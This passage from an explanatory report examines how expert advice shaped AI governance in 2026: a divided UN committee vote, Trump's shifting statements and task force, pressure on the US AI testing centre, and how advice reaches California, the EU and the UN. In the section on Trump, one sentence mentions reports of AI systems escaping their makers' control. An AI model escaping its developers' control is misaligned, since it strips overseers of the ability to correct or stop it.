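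In late November, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, voted on a Russian draft resolution about AI. The draft called for wider access to AI in developing countries and said that AI should not become the privilege of a few states or companies. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release. Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), from Russian state media, gives 42 abstentions. The full Assembly is due to consider the text in December.

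Governments could vote against this draft without rejecting the panel's science. In Geneva, the European Union had stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. But the division shows that the panel's evidence has done little to help governments agree on what the UN should do about AI. Secretary-General Guterres is now asking for safeguards as well as talks. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported his appeal the day before EconoTimes reported the vote.

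### The United States: advice declined and advice absorbed

The US government is not among those that nominated advisers to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and its reason is unclear. American researchers still took part, including Narayanan and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official.

The US government's objection to international rules is much clearer. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development". A less senior White House official had spoken in Geneva about adoption and economic growth.

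The same government does want to know what the most advanced models can do. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 that lets AI companies voluntarily give the federal government up to thirty days' access to a model before release. The order rules out any compulsory licence. Officials may therefore learn a great deal about a dangerous model without having the power under this order to stop its release.

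President Donald Trump's statements on AI shifted during the autumn. On 14 September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). The same month, he asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026), though he added that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

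Trump moved from dismissing the gravest risk to accepting that somebody must manage AI's risks, but he showed no sign of wanting strict rules. The change is hard to credit to an advisory body. The request for self-policing followed alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, so the incidents may have mattered more than any expert's interpretation of them.

By November Trump had set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. That report could become important, since a president can less easily dismiss advice he requested from advisers he chose.

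The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence assesses the safety of new AI models. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), another Associated Press story published by ABC News, two unnamed former officials said that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

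The centre was in a weak position to resist pressure. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

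A tester who briefs the White House directly may have more influence than one who publishes reports that nobody there reads, but without publication, outsiders cannot compare what the testers found with what the president did, so they could not tell if he ignored a serious warning. The evidence for the reporting arrangement comes from only two anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The evidence that publication has stopped is stronger, because anyone can check it.

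### What makes advice count, and how anyone can tell

None of the four governments has to follow its experts' advice. The routes by which advice reaches a government differ in how easily the government can ignore it and how much of a record this leaves.

| Route | What gives the advice force | How a government can avoid it | Best evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Legislators write it into a bill | Leave parts out, as with audits | A committee's comparison of the bill with the report |
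| European Union | An alert opens up legal powers | Decline to use the powers | No alert mentioned by July 2026 |
| United Nations | States negotiate an agreement | Listen and agree to meet again | Participants' impressions |
| United States | The president or Congress chooses to use it | Stay away, or keep the findings private | Little that outsiders can see |

California's experts had an advantage over the delegates in Geneva because there was a decision for their advice to affect. The governor had asked for it after vetoing one bill, and a senator was ready to write another. This advantage had little to do with the quality of the experts' work.

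The working group could also turn its evidence into principles for legislators, which the international bodies may not do. At a February meeting on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and Nelson said that a layer was missing between scientific evidence and legislation, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Bengio suggested that scientists could describe several policies and their likely consequences without choosing one. Done well, this would make an assessment easier to use and still leave the decision to governments. But leaving a policy off the list, or describing its drawbacks at greater length, can amount to a recommendation.

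It is easy to credit a report with a law that matches it without checking which came first. At the same meeting, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo responded to Bengio's remarks about harmful AI-generated images by describing a law that makes online services remove them once notified. Singapore had passed the law the year before, so the 2026 report cannot have caused it.

A citation is better evidence, though it proves only that someone read the report. California's Assembly committee repeatedly cites the first *International AI Safety Report* and quotes its account of the evidence dilemma, so the report reached a legislature that had not commissioned it. The most convincing evidence would be a provision that no powerful group already wanted and that appeared only after the experts proposed it. The closest case in California was independent audits, which companies had reason to oppose, and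 the experts' proposal failed. The European system could provide a clearer test. If the panel issues an alert and the Commission then demands documents from the company, the dates and the legal basis will show whether the alert led to the demand.

Bengio's several posts also make influence harder to trace, because governments that adopt similar rules may simply have listened to the same person.

Even when a government follows advice, people may be no safer. Teo warned that badly targeted rules can amount to "a false promise to our citizens", who believe the state has protected them when it hasn't. California's law could fail in that way if companies publish thorough safety plans and nobody outside the companies checks whether the plans work.
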